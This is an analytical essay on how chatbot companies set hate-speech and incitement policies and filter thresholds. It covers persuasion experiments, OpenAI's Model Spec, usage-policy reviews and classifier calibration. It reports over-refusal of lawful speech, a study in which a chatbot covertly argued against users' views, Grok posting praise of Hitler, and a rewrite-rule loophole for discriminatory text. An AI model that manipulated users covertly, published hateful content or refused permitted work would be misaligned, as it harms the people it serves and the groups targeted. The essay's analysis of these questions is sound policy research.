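Calvet-Bademunt worries that a few providers will steer what millions of people write. He imagines Google's Gemini helping Gmail users draft messages for some viewpoints and refusing to help with others. The Council of Europe observes that few companies have the data, talent and computing power to build base models, and that users can't easily move their history from one chatbot to another, which makes them less likely to leave.

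Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that even if both sides of a dispute have equal access to the best models, the suppliers can tilt the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

A user who gets a refusal can try another chatbot, but this helps only to the extent that companies disagree about what to refuse. Suppose three chatbots each refuse 20% of lawful requests for speeches on some contested subject. If their refusals are unrelated, all three will refuse the same request only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they follow similar policies and refuse identical requests, the figure stays at 20%.

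Some users also can't choose which model they use. A pupil whose school provides only one homework app has to accept its limits or do without. Smaller companies are adding variety by adapting existing models for particular tasks, but the Council of Europe sees these companies as structurally dependent on the builders of the base models.

### Agents that publish directly

The premise about limited reach does not apply to agents and chatbots that publish by themselves, as Grok did. Calvet-Bademunt allows for this and suggests that a company may want stricter rules for a tool that automatically posts comments on Facebook than for a private chatbot.

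The same model can answer a user in private and post in public. A joke that may be harmless in a private chat can reach thousands of people if the model has the password to an account. A company that wanted to be lenient in private would have to adjust the model's strictness to the tools it can use at that moment. At a Capitol Hill panel in September 2026, Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology listed agents that act in the world among the open questions for free-speech law (transcript in NetCaucus, 2026).

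Even a private reply could do harm if it persuaded its reader to hate a group. How likely this is depends on how persuasive models are, which also matters for the opposing argument.

### The case for restraint

The argument that chatbots should refuse to produce incitement, and accept some errors in doing so, also has four premises:

1. Incitement to hatred harms the people it targets.
2. Models make it cheaper, more plentiful or more persuasive.
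3. A company that refuses reduces the supply, even though other models exist.
4. The loss of lawful speech is small enough to accept.

In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives the best-known account of how such speech does harm. He argues that it attacks people's dignity, meaning their standing as ordinary members of society who can shop, work and send their children to school without expecting hostility. People need to be able to take this standing for granted, and hateful posters and leaflets undermine that assurance for the targeted group. They also show other haters that they are not alone. Waldron distinguishes the harm to dignity from hurt feelings, and does not think the law should protect people from offence.

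Nadine Strossen, a law professor and former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, argues against hate speech laws in *HATE* (2018). She considers them too vague to apply fairly, and says officials have often used the discretion this gives them against minorities and dissenters. She also doubts that the laws reduce hatred, and prefers to answer hateful speech with more speech. But she accepts that the state may punish speech that directly causes specific, imminent and serious harm, including intentional incitement to imminent violence.

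Waldron and Strossen therefore disagree less about the call to attack than about hateful text that doesn't call for immediate action. Neither argument applies fully to chatbots. Waldron is concerned with what members of a group see around them, which doesn't include a chatbot's private replies. His argument gives a strong reason to refuse the leaflet, which the user intends to distribute, but little reason to refuse the historian's translation. Strossen is mainly concerned with governments, which can imprison people. A chatbot company can't, but a vague content policy gives it similar discretion over which opinions to help with.

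### How persuasive are models?

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four persuasion experiments, with 6,923 people as targets and 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers gave most of the human persuaders time to prepare and offered the best of them prizes of up to £1,000.

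| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points above control | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Debaters who returned after about eight hours of coaching, with the option to practise against the AI that had beaten them, still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

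In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, though, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who responded again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on giving had also disappeared when the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later.

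Participants in these studies had agreed to a conversation in which the other side tried to persuade them. Velez and colleagues instead tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. The 3,160 American voters they recruited used a purpose-built chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

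The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, and the data are compatible with no effect on that question. On a combined measure of three questions, the researchers found a small effect. The single open conversation moved support for the payment by 21 points. Covert persuasion had few opportunities because 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to bring it up. Users in this group were also more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

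These experiments tested policy views and donations, not hatred. Attitudes to an ethnic group may be harder to change than opinions on basic income, which Velez and colleagues chose partly because few Americans hold firm views on it. Average effects are also a poor guide to the risk of incitement, because a text that leaves almost everyone unmoved could still push one reader towards violence.

With that caution, the results suggest that a company would struggle to spread hatred by inserting it into unrelated conversations. They are less reassuring about users who request propaganda. A leaflet's limited space prevents a model from persuading by writing more, but even at human length the AI matched coached debaters, whose effect of 9.7 points was about twice that of ordinary people. If this carries over from conversations to leaflets, a chatbot could make an ordinary agitator about as persuasive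 as a very good one. The participants' inability to spot false claims is also worrying, since dangerous speech can rest on a false rumour.

The same evidence strengthens the case for latitude. If models are so persuasive, a campaigner whose lawful speech they refuse to write is at a disadvantage against an opponent who gets their help.

### More text, and more readers

Models can also increase the supply of hateful text without making it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI removes the need for many human workers, which used to limit influence campaigns. AI saves little work on a slogan, which anyone can write in seconds, but more on long essays, translations into several languages, or many variants of one message.

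Machines write a growing share of social media posts, according to research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, but that trend covers posts of every kind. To find out how much hatred models have added, researchers would need to count the hateful posts that models wrote and estimate how many of those posts people would otherwise have written themselves. More posts also do not necessarily mean more readers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. This supports Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama's preference for restraint at the point of publication.

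### Does refusal reduce the supply?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files needed to run it. Anyone with suitable hardware can use the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to refuse less. Someone who wants a leaflet calling for an attack can therefore use such a model or write the leaflet themselves.

Refusal can still reduce the supply of hateful material, because some people will not bother to try another model. Suppose 100 people ask a popular chatbot for hateful leaflets. If it refuses and 60 give up, the refusal has prevented 60 leaflets, even though all 100 people could have used an open-weight model.

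But people with lawful requests also give up. If the chatbot wrongly refuses 100 of them and 80 don't try anywhere else, the refusals have stopped a larger share of the lawful work than of the hateful work. This could easily happen, since a committed propagandist has more reason to persist than a pupil with homework. It would be less likely if most hateful requests came from people acting on impulse. Other models therefore weaken both arguments, because they make refusal less effective against hatred and less burdensome for lawful speech. Which argument they weaken more depends on which group is more willing to look elsewhere.

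### How much lawful speech is at stake?

A company that refused only clear calls to violence, and made few mistakes, would block very little lawful speech. It would block more as it widened the rule to cover hateful opinions, then offensive ones, then subjects on which people often say offensive things.

A low overall rate of over-refusal can hide this loss. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations. A model that refused every one of those would raise its overall refusal rate by at most 0.3 percentage points, while leaving its users unable to discuss a major political issue with it. If it refused only one side's requests, the increase would be smaller, but the harm to fair debate would probably be greater. Whether the loss is tolerable therefore depends on both the number of refusals and how they are spread across subjects and viewpoints.

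## The written content policy: permissive and restrictive designs

The wording of a company's rules partly determines how much lawful speech it blocks. A ban on "hateful content" could cover anything from a call for a massacre to a tasteless joke. If the policy doesn't define the term, the people who train the model and tune the filters have to decide what it covers, usually out of public view.

AI companies often put their rules for users and their rules for models in separate documents. A usage policy covers what customers may do with a product, while OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec is meant mainly for human readers, and publishing it helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". If a chatbot declines to write a villain's monologue for a novelist, for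 example, the novelist can check whether the company intended that.

### Four questions for a hate speech rule

In 2019 David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, put forward four questions for internet companies to consider when they write rules on hate speech. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues applied them to chatbots:

1. Which people or groups does the rule protect?
2. What harm justifies it?
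3. Which content does it cover?
4. Which users does it exempt, such as journalists who report on hate speech?

No list of forbidden content can cover every case, and stating the harm a rule is meant to prevent helps people apply it to the cases the list leaves out. A rule meant to prevent violence gives little reason to block the historian's translation, while a rule meant to spare readers distress might justify blocking it.

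The reviewers collected the terms and usage policies of eight companies in May and June 2025. They checked whether each company named a legitimate aim for its rule, such as protecting the rights of others, and whether it had considered if the rule was necessary.

| Company | Protected groups | Harm | Content covered | Exempt users | Legitimate aim | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No | No | No |
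| Anthropic | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Google | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

The seven companies with a rule on hate speech earned 4 passes out of a possible 28 on Kaye's questions, and the reviewers call some of those generous. Anthropic passed the question on content because its rule gave some detail, for instance by forbidding customers to "promote discriminatory practices or behaviors against individuals or groups" on the basis of protected attributes. DeepSeek simply banned content that was "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar", which would cover even a fictional villain who swears but expresses no hatred.

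Mistral AI was the only company to meet the criterion on protected groups, because its usage policy had a closed list: race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste. Its terms of service had another list, which ended in "etc." Anthropic failed because its list ended in "any other identifying trait". Failing it for this seems a little harsh. A closed list gives users clearer notice, but it leaves out any group its drafters forgot, and Germany's criminal law on incitement also has an open category.

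Google's policy had exceptions for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations", but the reviewers didn't count them because it was unclear how Google would apply them. A novelist might benefit from the exceptions but could not rely on them.

The four companies passed the necessity test on weaker evidence, which came from their system cards (the reports that companies publish about new models) and public statements, not their policies. Meta, for example, had reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. The necessity test requires a company to compare refusal with other tools and choose the one that interferes least with speech. A falling refusal rate suggests that a company is trying to restrict less, but it doesn't show that the company made this comparison and chose accordingly.

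xAI had no rule on hate speech. Its terms only warned that Grok might respond with coarse language, crude humour, sexual situations or violence, depending on the features and language that users chose. In the wider ranking, xAI scored 11 of 16 points for its terms and policies, well ahead of Anthropic, which came second with 7. The scoring therefore seems to favour having no rule over having a vague one. That makes sense if the main danger is a company that forbids too much on paper. But xAI still announced a ban on hate speech in Grok's posts in July 2025. For users, an unwritten ban is even harder to predict than a vague one.

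### OpenAI's rule on hateful content

The usage policies give little idea of how a company wants its model to handle a difficult request. The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) is much more specific. It goes far beyond incitement and forbids the model to generate any hateful content against protected groups, including "slurs, insults, and any language that demeans or dehumanizes". The rule has the highest level of authority, which OpenAI calls "root", so neither a user nor a company building on the model can switch it off.

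The document's examples show how much the model's response should depend on protected characteristics. If a user asks for a roommate advertisement that says "no white people", the model should write the advertisement without the exclusion, but it should comply if the user asks for one that says "no parents". It should decline to write taunts about a schoolmate being gay, but it should write jokes about a computer science professor's height and baldness if he asks for them, because an explicit request overrides the rule against ordinary abuse.

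OpenAI makes an exception for references to hateful content "from an objective point of view" in critical, analytical or educational contexts. In one example, a user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful. An acceptable reply quotes one line, labels it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanizes people, but quoting the line without the explanation breaks the rule.

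This exception depends on what the reply contains, whereas Kaye's question is about who the user is. Judging the reply is probably better for a chatbot, because the model can't check whether someone is a journalist. It can, however, include the criticism in its reply, so anyone who wants to spread the propaganda has to remove it first.

The approach works less well for fiction. A villain's hateful monologue isn't written from an objective point of view, and a novelist can't have him stop to explain why he is wrong. OpenAI's rule on erotica and gore lists artistic contexts among its exceptions, but its rule on hateful content doesn't. A model could still treat the monologue as depicting hatred rather than endorsing it, but the rule's wording gives little support for that reading. The history teacher who wants a complete 1930s-style radio speech has a similar problem, and might get an annotated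 extract instead.

### Rewriting the user's own text

The historian and the forum moderator can rely on a separate rule. OpenAI allows the model to translate, paraphrase, summarize or classify text the user supplies, even if the model would not write such text itself. The model should add no "new disallowed content". The user has to paste in the text, so the historian can't just give the pamphlet's title and ask the model to find it.

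OpenAI reasons that a user who already has a text gains little power to do harm when the model transforms it, and that other tools can translate or check spelling anyway. It also points to legitimate uses, including content moderation. The first argument is strongest for dangerous information, such as a list of chemicals, which is about as dangerous in one language as in another to someone who reads both. It is weaker for propaganda, which does harm by reaching and persuading people, because a translation can bring a pamphlet to a new audience.

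The rule also creates a way around the ban on new hateful text. The model should refuse to write a discriminatory advertisement, but it might improve one if a user types a clumsy draft and asks for better grammar. OpenAI accepts that the model often lacks the context to detect such misuse, and relies on measures outside the model, such as blocking particular requests and monitoring for unusual activity.

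The Model Spec also treats disallowed content in disguised form, such as a cipher, as the content itself, so the coded joke would probably break the rule if the model recognised the code. It permits the immigration speech for a broad audience, but not if the user wants it to play on the fears of a particular demographic group. If local law requires the model to leave out something that OpenAI would allow, the model has to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

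OpenAI has since revised the document. The August 2026 changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerned teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, along with smaller edits. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the whole text around five values, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as a way to help models use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same ranking of whose instructions prevail. OpenAI therefore seems unlikely to have reversed its policy on hate, although the wording of individual rules may have changed.

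Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. A model with good judgment might see that a novelist's villain is harmless, but the novelist would find it harder than under written rules to predict its decision or show afterwards that it was mistaken. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone can't settle such questions, because people disagree about values, and that without written rules the public has nothing specific to debate.

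### Three designs compared

Three simplified policies show what is at stake in the wording.

- **Incitement only.** The model refuses incitement to hatred but not other hate speech.
- **Hate speech with exceptions.** The model refuses all hate speech, except in fiction, scholarship and reporting, or when it rewrites the user's own text.
- **Nothing demeaning.** The model refuses any text that demeans a person or group, whatever its purpose.

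The table applies them to the seven test requests, on the assumption that users are telling the truth about themselves.

| Request | Incitement only | Hate speech with exceptions | Nothing demeaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to attack | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Athletes post | Writes it | Writes it without insults | Depends on whether the company finds the argument itself demeaning |
| Immigration speech | Writes it, short of inciting hostility to immigrants | Writes it without vilifying immigrants | Writes a cautious version |
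| Villain's monologue | Writes it | Writes it as fiction | Refuses, or softens the villain |
| Translation | Writes it if the rule considers purpose | Writes it as scholarship | Refuses |
| Polite rewrite | Refuses if a call for discrimination remains | Writes it as the user's own text | Writes it if nothing demeaning remains |
| Coded joke | Writes it | Refuses if the model knows the code | Refuses if the model knows the code |

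All three policies block the leaflet, so the case for a rule that covers more than incitement has to rest on other requests. The best is probably OpenAI's example of a bully who wants taunts about a gay schoolmate. The taunts don't urge anyone to do anything, so a ban on incitement alone would let the model write them, even though they could badly hurt a particular child. A company could cover them with a separate rule against harassment and keep its rule on hatred narrow.

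A policy that bans only incitement isn't always the most permissive option. It forbids the model from politely rewriting a user's text if the rewrite keeps a demand for discrimination, whereas the policy with exceptions allows this because the user supplied the text. If the company judges incitement by the words alone, the model also has to refuse to translate the historian's pamphlet, so even the narrow policy needs either an exception or a way to consider the purpose of a request.

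Exceptions have a drawback too, because they give people a reason to lie. Someone who wants a hateful speech can call it a chapter of a novel. A company can make this lie less useful by allowing hateful language only in a reply that is actually fiction, with a scene, other characters and perhaps someone who argues back. The user could still cut out the speech, but that would take some work, and the model would be less likely to produce a standalone manifesto by accident.

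The policy against anything demeaning is the hardest to apply consistently, although it is the simplest to state. Some readers find the athletes post demeaning because of its conclusion, however politely the model words it, while others find it demeaning to call the post's supporters bigots. To choose between these views, staff have only their own sense of what is insulting.

The broader policies also stop more lawful speech even when they work perfectly. Suppose that, of 1,000 requests that mention a minority, 10 ask for incitement, 90 ask for text that is demeaning but lawful, and 900 ask for neither. A ban on incitement stops 10 requests, while a ban on anything demeaning stops 100, of which 90 are lawful. The broader ban will probably also cause more mistakes, because more ordinary requests resemble what it forbids. Few people would mistake harsh criticism of a religion's teaching on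 women for incitement, but a cautious model could easily mistake it for a demeaning remark about believers.

A narrow rule on hatred combined with a rule against harassing individuals seems the better starting point for private conversations. The case for a hate speech rule with exceptions is stronger when the model writes for publication, because slurs and vilification then reach the people they target.

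### What Grok's instructions changed

Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 is the obvious example of the risks of permissive wording, but it is not clear which wording caused it. xAI first deleted an instruction it had added a few days earlier, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated.

When xAI apologised later that week, it blamed other instructions, including ones to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about offending politically correct people. xAI said it had run experiments to identify the lines responsible and had since removed them.

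Both explanations include some permissive wording, but xAI's also includes an instruction to imitate. On a social network where some users post extremist material, a chatbot that matches their tone will sometimes sound like an extremist, even if nobody has told it to be daring. Either instruction might have been harmless without the other. To find out, researchers would have to give the chatbot the same posts with and without each instruction. xAI could have run this test, so its explanation deserves some credence, but it also had an interest in presenting the failure as a technical accident.

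The instruction about political incorrectness also differed from a permissive content policy. A policy that allows the athletes post affects only users who request it, whereas an instruction not to shy away from certain claims applies to every reply and can push the model towards a style as well as remove a limit. The condition that claims should be well substantiated evidently did not prevent this, though it would have ruled out conspiracy theories if Grok had followed it.

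There is some evidence that xAI could remove the fault without making its model restrictive. When Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tested Grok 4 between late August and early September 2025, it answered all of their lawful but controversial requests. But they used its developer interface, so the test doesn't show how the account on X would have behaved. The episode is good evidence that a company should test a change of wording before applying it to a chatbot that publishes its own replies, but much weaker evidence that allowing lawful but offensive speech on request leads to praise of Hitler.

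### Do models follow the written rules?

A well-worded policy helps only if the model follows it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong ones elsewhere. In addition, OpenAI deliberately writes the Spec up to about three months ahead of what its models do. A user who finds a mismatch may therefore have found either a fault or a rule that has not yet taken effect.

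Measuring the mismatch between a written policy and public preferences depends on how the policy is interpreted. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared how about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked possible replies to sensitive requests with how a model ranked them according to the Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around the limits of speech, including political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. But some of the gap may come from the model's reading of the document. OpenAI gives the example of a line about generally fulfilling requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which careful readers could interpret in several ways. The participants also all read English, and they judged each request separately, without considering the effects of many people making the same request.

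In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, OpenAI researchers Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six models with 596 short conversations covering 225 specific points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the researchers counted a reply as compliant only if its median grade was 6 or 7.

| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
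| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement over GPT-4o is probably real, although the test slightly favours newer models because OpenAI trained the older ones before it wrote some of the rules. The most compliant model was also the grader, so if it misreads the document, it will mark replies based on the same misreading as correct. Guo and Wolfe reduced this risk by giving the grader a short guide to each conversation and checking the guides against human judgments of sample replies.

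The figures provide very little evidence about hatred in particular, because 596 conversations cover 225 points, an average of fewer than three each. A model that broke a rule in one case out of five would still have about an even chance of passing three tests in a row (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The conversations were also simple and included no attempts to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe describe the result as a low-resolution view and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how often each situation comes up or how much it matters.

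Outside researchers can avoid relying on one company's model to grade its own replies. *SpecEval* (2025), which evaluates how well models follow their developers' published specifications, varies both the model under test and the model that judges it. If a reply passes with one judge and fails with another, either a judge has made a mistake or the rule is unclear. When the rule uses a phrase such as "demeans or dehumanizes", unclear wording is quite likely the cause, and a better-trained model would not fix the wording.

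GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes this kind of behavioural evidence from evidence about the developer's process, and finds significant gaps in both. Tests can show that a model refuses to write the villain's monologue, but outsiders mostly depend on what the company chooses to disclose to learn whether the refusal came from the written rule, a training example or an instruction someone added at short notice.

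## Classifier filters and the choice of threshold

A classifier filter applies a written policy by scoring each text and blocking those that score above a threshold. Engineers can measure how good the scores are, but the choice of threshold depends on how bad it is to block an acceptable text compared with letting an inciting one through, which no measurement can settle.

### Why a word list fails

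The simplest filter blocks any text that contains a word on a list. A list of slurs would do badly on the seven test requests. It would probably block the villain's monologue and the historian's translation, and it would block the forum moderator's request because of the comment pasted into it. But it would pass a leaflet that called for an attack in ordinary words, and a courteous version of the forum comment that still asked shops to turn a group away. It would also pass the coded joke unless the company added the code words to the list, and then it would block everyone who used those words innocently.

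Listing longer phrases doesn't help much. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, their paper on building OpenAI's moderation filter, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give four sentences that share a phrase about immigrants. Three are hateful, and two of those misspell the violent word to disguise it. The fourth spells it correctly, but only to warn that people who threaten immigrants go to jail. A list that contained the violent word would block the warning and pass the two disguised threats.

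### Building a filter

The developer first chooses the filter's categories. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation filter, and OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists its 13 categories, four of which deal with abuse.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Hate | Text that voices, incites or promotes hatred of people for their race, ethnicity, nationality, caste, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability |
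| Hate/threatening | Hateful text that also includes violence or serious harm towards the group |
| Harassment | Harassing language towards any target, including hatred of groups outside the list above, such as chess players |
| Harassment/threatening | Harassment that also includes violence or serious harm |

None of these matches incitement to hatred. The hate category is too broad, because it includes text that expresses hatred without urging action. The threatening version is too narrow, because it misses nonviolent incitement to discrimination, such as a call to refuse a minority service or housing. A company that wanted to block only incitement would need its own category.

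People then label example texts, following instructions that have to settle the difficult cases. In the scheme that Markov and colleagues used, quoting hate speech to comment on it does not count as hateful. A historian's annotated translation would probably pass under that rule, but it is less clear whether a bare translation would. The researchers found that when instructions were imprecise, labellers relied on their own judgment, and the resulting inconsistent labels impaired the filter's training.

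Hateful examples are also hard to find. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, 0.17% of texts were hateful and 0.03% were hateful and threatening. At that rate, labellers would have to read a million texts to find 300 that were both. The researchers instead used an early version of the filter to pick out texts with high or uncertain scores. Among these texts, the two shares were 3.09% and 0.67%.

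They replaced the last layer of a small language model with eight small networks, each of which produces a score for one category. Training adjusts the model so that each score moves towards 1 for examples in its category and towards 0 for the others. The filter picks up any pattern that separates the two sets, including accidental ones. An early version classified the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful with high confidence. To correct this, the researchers added training sentences that applied the same insult to a group of people in one case and to an object, such as a blanket, in another.

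Adding 69,000 such sentences raised the filter's score for hate from 0.417 to 0.551, where a perfect filter scores 1. The score combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are hateful, and recall, the share of hateful texts that the filter flags, across all possible thresholds. Even so, the researchers could not fully remove the bias against some groups.

OpenAI's current filter, built on GPT-4o, scores 0.790 for hate and 0.711 for hate/threatening on the company's own test set. The score is lower for the category closer to incitement, but the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the measure tends to fall when a category is rare in the test data.

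### What a score means

A filter's scores are calibrated if they match real frequencies, so that about 30% of the texts it scores at 0.3 belong to the category. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) said that the new filter's scores represented the probability of a policy violation more accurately than before. The company's guide for developers, *Moderation*, is more cautious, recommending that scores be treated as signals and not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that developers may have to readjust their thresholds when the company upgrades the filter, and that the filter can flag a model's refusal because the refusal discusses the harmful content.

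Many filters are poorly calibrated. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asked general-purpose language models and dedicated filters whether to flag each of about 1,400 texts. All six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident, while the dedicated filters were better calibrated. Hu then converted each model's scores to log-odds, divided them by a constant fitted to labelled examples, and converted them back. This simple correction pulled extreme scores towards the middle and reduced the calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6. It did not change the order in which a model ranked the texts, so it did not make the model any better at recognising harm.

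Some filters can't be adjusted this easily. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a filter that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The filter put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, so moving the threshold had almost no effect. When it was allowed to wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless texts, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

Even a well-calibrated filter can give wrong probabilities when the share of inciting texts changes. Developers often test filters on sets in which about half the texts are harmful. On such a set, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is inciting. If only 1 reply in 1,000 is inciting in actual use, correcting for this multiplies the odds by 1/999, which gives 9 to 999, or a probability below 1%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves the general rule. The rule assumes that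 inciting texts look the same in the test set as in actual use, and that harmless texts do too. A company that applied a threshold of 0.5 to the uncorrected scores would block many replies that were almost certainly harmless.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a filter gives a reply a calibrated probability p of being incitement. Let C_miss be the harm from a miss and C_block the harm from a wrongful block, and assume that correct decisions do no harm.

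- If the filter passes the reply, it makes a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_miss.
- If the filter blocks the reply, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block.

Blocking is the better choice when (1 − p) × C_block is less than p × C_miss. Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

Elkan derives a more general version, in which correct decisions can also have costs. Only the ratio between the two costs matters, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to either error.

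| How bad is a miss? | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 99 times as bad as a wrongful block | 0.01 |
| 9 times as bad | 0.1 |
| Equally bad | 0.5 |
| One ninth as bad | 0.9 |

A filter with a low threshold blocks replies that are probably acceptable. At a threshold of 0.1, about nine in ten of the replies that score just above it are acceptable. Blocking them can still be rational. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

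The next table shows how three thresholds would affect replies to the test requests. The scores are invented, and the filter's only input is the finished text.

| Reply | Score | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to attack | 0.97 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Athletes post | 0.04 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Immigration speech | 0.15 | Blocks | Passes | Passes |
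| Villain's monologue | 0.60 | Blocks | Blocks | Passes |
| Translation | 0.70 | Blocks | Blocks | Passes |
| Polite rewrite | 0.20 | Blocks | Passes | Passes |
| Coded joke | 0.02 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The highest threshold looks best here only because the leaflet is so blatant. A leaflet that presented the attack as self-defence might score 0.8 and pass the filter.

### Who bears which cost

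The choice of threshold depends on how serious it is to miss hateful text compared with wrongly blocking legitimate text. Someone who agrees with Waldron that hateful leaflets undermine a minority's assurance that its members can live ordinary lives will consider a miss very serious, while someone who shares Strossen's worries about vague limits on speech will give more weight to wrongful blocks. They could agree on every statistic about a filter and still choose different thresholds, because they disagree about the value of speech and the harm it does.

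A miss mainly harms the group that the text attacks, while a wrongful block harms the user. A hateful reply can end up in the news, whereas a pupil who is refused help with a speech for homework will probably give up. A company that considered only its own interests would therefore tend to choose a lower threshold than one that gave users' interests full weight.

One ratio is unlikely to suit every text. In Elkan's example, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment depends on its size. Similarly, missing a call to violence is usually worse than missing a demeaning joke, and missing either is worse if an agent is about to post it publicly. A company could set a low threshold for threatening hate and a higher one for other hate, or use stricter settings for agents than for private chats.

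A company that leaves a calibrated filter at a default threshold of 0.5 is in effect treating blocking legitimate speech and letting incitement through as equally bad, even if no one there has considered the question.

### A million replies

Because incitement is rare, most of what even a good filter blocks is not incitement. Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies, of which 1,000 are inciting. At one threshold, the filter blocks 95% of the inciting replies and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. At a stricter threshold, it blocks 99% of the inciting replies and wrongly blocks 3% of the rest.

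| | 95% caught, 1% wrongly flagged | 99% caught, 3% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Inciting replies blocked | 950 | 990 |
| Misses | 50 | 10 |
| Wrongful blocks | 9,990 | 29,970 |
| Share of blocks that are wrongful | 91% | 97% |

The stricter threshold catches 40 more inciting replies but wrongly blocks 19,980 more acceptable ones, or about 500 for each additional inciting reply caught. It is worth adopting only if missing an inciting reply is at least 500 times as bad as blocking an acceptable one.

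The looser threshold causes about 10.5 wrongful blocks for each inciting reply it catches. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful block, this is slightly worse than having no filter, because the 950 catches offset only 8,550 of the 9,990 wrongful blocks. This agrees with the formula. On average, only 8.7% of the flagged replies are inciting, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the filter must be flagging many replies that it should pass. The company should raise the threshold rather than remove the filter.

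Incitement is rare, at least on social media. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate speech. None of the classifiers had both high precision and high recall at any threshold. GPT-5.1, which gave a verdict on each tweet instead of a score, had high recall but very low precision.

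Many of the false alarms were offensive tweets that didn't target a protected group, and others quoted or mentioned hatred without expressing it. The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets, with about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2% by score. Even in that group, only about 1 tweet in 20 would have been hateful, because hateful tweets were so rare overall.

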